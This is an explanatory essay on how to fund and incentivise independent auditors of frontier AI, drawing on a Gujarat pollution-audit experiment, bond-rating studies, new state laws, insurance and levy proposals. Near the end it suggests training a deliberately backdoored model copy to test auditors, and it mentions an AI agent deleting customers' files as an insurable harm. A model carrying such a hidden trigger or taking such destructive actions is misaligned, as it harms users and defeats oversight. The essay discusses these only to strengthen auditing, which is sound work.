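Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a certified auditor, which measures pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their certificates. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

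Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it, and the rest kept the old system. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
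- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

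Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid them. This suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour, and that the result didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

Factories also polluted less under the new arrangement. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was more likely to act on honest audits of factories far over a limit. It often threatened to close factories more than ten times over a limit or cut off their electricity, but seldom did so to those slightly over.

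The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Over a longer period, auditors and re-checkers might have learned to collude. The central pool also held money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether factories would have agreed to fund it.

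### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging borrowers, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Changes in companies' finances can't explain this, because they would have affected both agencies' ratings.

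The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study had no independent re-check, so S&P's earlier ratings might have been too harsh. But that wouldn't easily explain why S&P raised ratings only where it or the borrower had most to gain.

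Charging investors can also create a conflict of interest, because those who already own a bond lose money when its rating falls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that clients' positions can bias the ratings they pay for, though less so when a company's investors are sophisticated. AI customers could have a similar conflict, since a bank that has built its services on one model might dislike a bad report on it almost as much as the developer does.

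### AVERI's plan for frontier audits

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most advanced AI. Its main aim is to make such audits possible, not to become the industry's auditor. It had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

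*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the fourth they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth level. The paper recommends the first for frontier developers in general and the second, with deeper access, as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

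Under the plan, an audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. AI companies often update their models, so auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring. Assurance would therefore be a recurring cost, like the software licences that one-time grants did not cover.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies, and could serve the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat. They list insurers, business customers, regulators' funds and industry levies as alternatives to charging the audited company, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work.

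### Laws that leave the choice to developers

Most of the new American laws and bills still let the developer hire its own auditor. Illinois has gone furthest. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

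The $2 million audit in the earlier example was worth only $1 million to the developer, so buying it would have a net cost of $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation. The higher fine for later violations, and the embarrassment of openly breaking the law, should persuade most developers to buy some kind of audit, but they might choose the superficial $50,000 one. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions the law's rules on auditors' access and on publishing results, which are meant to make that harder.

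California will designate private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as competent to assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. Under an earlier version of the bill, SB 813, companies that obtained certification would have received some protection from lawsuits (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 only makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit, not conclusive evidence (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs.

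An IVO in California may charge the developer market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, so an IVO's future income may still depend on what it finds. Virginia has also passed a law on IVOs, but the law imposes no requirements on developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill in the House of Representatives, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also create federally licensed IVOs to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

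This rule gives an IVO a reason to report faults if somebody is likely enough to discover the ones it hides. Suppose an IVO expects $3 million in future profit from one developer and $20 million from its other clients. If it reports a serious fault, it loses the developer and keeps the $20 million. If it hides the fault, it keeps all $23 million but loses everything if somebody finds out. Hiding the fault is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above about 13%. If only a disaster would reveal the fault, that chance may be 1%. A 20% chance of a thorough re-check, as in Gujarat, would make reporting the fault more profitable.

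The bill was still awaiting consideration in late August, according to Capitol Releases, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the bill's framework would override new state laws on third-party audits.

In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. Companies that sign it must have independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues report that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January. The EU's AI Act also requires a "conformity assessment" before certain high-risk systems go on sale. Many providers can do this assessment themselves, and those that need an outside body generally choose it and pay its fees.

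Testing a large model takes a lot of computing, so free access is worth a lot of money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company it was investigating, to examine a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR refuses money from AI companies, but it would have had to raise another $400,000 to avoid relying on OpenAI's free credits. A fund that covered only evaluators' salaries would still leave them dependent on AI companies for computing.

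### What insurers could add

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider them natural buyers of audits. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of AVERI's donors, already offers AI insurance to businesses that pass an audit, which gives it a reason to care whether the audit was thorough. As in anaesthesia, an insurer can also learn from claims against many clients and offer safer clients a discount.

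But insurance doesn't increase the total incentive to prevent harm. An insurer that took over the developer's liability in the earlier example would save $1 million in expected claims if the developer bought the audit, so it could offer a discount of at most $1 million, half the $2 million fee. The discount could cover the fee only if the developer's liability doubled. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

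Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to pay for audits. It also leaves the developer to cover its own losses, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent them, at least up to the amount it could pay.

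Insurance should work best for common, moderate losses, such as when an AI agent deletes a customer's files. Insurers will see enough of these claims to learn which precautions help. Insurance should work less well for disasters, because insurers will have few claims to learn from and one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day.

### A levy on developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund closer to the Gujarat pool. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at the time. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund could buy 75 audits a year at $2 million each. The fund would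 also grow with the industry.

Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company does little of it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending would be fairer, since it covers money spent on training and evaluating models regardless of how a company accounts for it.

The plan relies on companies joining, but a developer that stayed out would save $30 million a year and still benefit from a safer industry, so the fund would probably need a legal levy to last. The fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a precedent. They help fund the agency's reviews, but a company can't choose its reviewer or get its money back if the FDA rejects its drug. However, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it should complete reviews, so even a compulsory fee can give the companies that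 pay it some influence.

A levy also wouldn't make developers admit auditors. In the earlier example, the developer would have refused even a free audit because it could delay the product. The law would have to require the developer to admit the auditors the fund sent.

Purely random assignment would also be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. SecureBio, for example, concentrates on biological risks. The fund could instead choose at random among the organisations qualified for a particular subject. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies.

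The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Is finding a fault rewarded? | Is recurring work covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | No, and the auditor may lose the client | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California's IVOs | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | No | Only while the developer keeps buying |
| EU code of practice | Developer, at least for access | Usually the developer | No | Yes, including after release |
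| Insurance | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, if it commissions the audit | Yes, through fewer claims | At each renewal |
| Levy and common fund | All large developers | The fund | Only if the fund pays for accuracy | While the levy lasts |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Government | No, but there is no client to lose | While the budget lasts |

### Paying auditors for what they find

Payment for results suits conditions like high blood pressure, but AI disasters are too rare to measure in the same way. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and audits halve that chance at five of them. Over a century, we would expect 5 disasters among the unaudited developers and 2.5 among the audited ones, which is too few to tell the groups apart reliably.

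A fund could instead pay auditors for each fault they find. This would reward effort but also encourage long lists of trivial faults. A scheme in Gujarat avoided that problem by paying pollution auditors for accuracy, judged by comparing each auditor's readings with a second team's. It worked because both teams measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods.

AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, writes that the planned audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also stresses how hard it is to build tests that measure what assessors intend. Two teams might agree because both missed the same fault. Unreliable tests also weaken the threat of losing a licence.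 If a re-check finds a hidden fault only half the time, a 20% chance of a re-check means a 10% chance of discovery, and the IVO in the example would do better to hide the fault.

A deliberate flaw could provide the missing benchmark. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI developer could train a copy of its model to behave badly in certain situations, and the fund could pay a bonus to auditors who discovered how. A bad score would be informative, but a good score wouldn't prove that an auditor can find everything, because natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

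### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Medicare can influence how most American hospitals behave because it pays for so many of their patients. It also bears part of the cost when hospital care goes wrong. Nobody pays AI developers on behalf of all the people their systems might harm. The nearest equivalent is a government that buys AI for its own use. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the systems they buy, with the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence, but this requirement wouldn't bind a developer that doesn't want government contracts.

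MedPAC's argument that packaged payment makes vendors compete on price doesn't transfer well to AI assurance either. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements, because the factories didn't need accurate measurements. Leaving the cost with developers is reasonable for tests they use to improve their own products, but for reports that outsiders rely on, it rewards cheap and lenient auditors.

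There are also far fewer frontier developers than hospitals. If a new testing method costs $50 million to develop, 5,000 hospitals could share the cost for $10,000 each, while ten AI developers would have to pay $5 million each. A company that spends $10 billion on AI can afford that, and it is easier to collect a levy from ten companies than from thousands. The small number is a bigger problem for research, because nobody can learn much by randomly dividing ten companies into two groups.

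Medicare kept paying for mammography software without good evidence that it worked. A law that requires annual AI audits but does not check their quality could similarly keep poor auditors in business.

### Trials that would compare the designs

The larger market for AI assurance has enough products for an experiment. Researchers could take 400 of them, such as recruitment software and hospital prediction models, and divide them at random into four groups of 100. In two groups the company would choose and pay its auditor, and in the other two a fund would. In one group of each kind, the auditors would know that a second team might re-check their work. Unannounced checks in all four groups would measure how often auditors had missed or hidden a fault. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this design would separate the effect of the re-checks from the effect of who chooses and pays.

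If the results resembled Gujarat's, auditors would wrongly clear about 29 products in the group with the ordinary arrangement and about five in the group with both changes. Chance would be unlikely to explain a difference that large. With five products in each group, researchers would expect one or two errors in the first group and none in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

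For frontier developers, researchers could randomise claims instead of companies. Each of ten developers might list 40 specific claims, for instance that a model refuses to help with certain cyberattacks. An auditor chosen by the developer would check a random half of them, and an auditor from the fund would check the rest. Each type of auditor would then check 200 claims in total. These would be weaker evidence than 200 separate products, because one developer's claims have a lot in common.

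The bond study suggests a cheaper way to compare payment arrangements. OpenAI's outside assessors already work on different financial terms, but they examine different things. If a paid assessor and a donor-funded one answered the same questions about the same model, with the same access, researchers could see which was more lenient. A few dozen such pairs could reveal a pattern, though a single pair would show little.

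Any of these studies should also follow what developers do next. Researchers could record how many confirmed faults a developer fixed within 90 days, then retest the model without warning. Illinois could start in 2028 by paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of its own audits and publishing how often the two teams disagreed.
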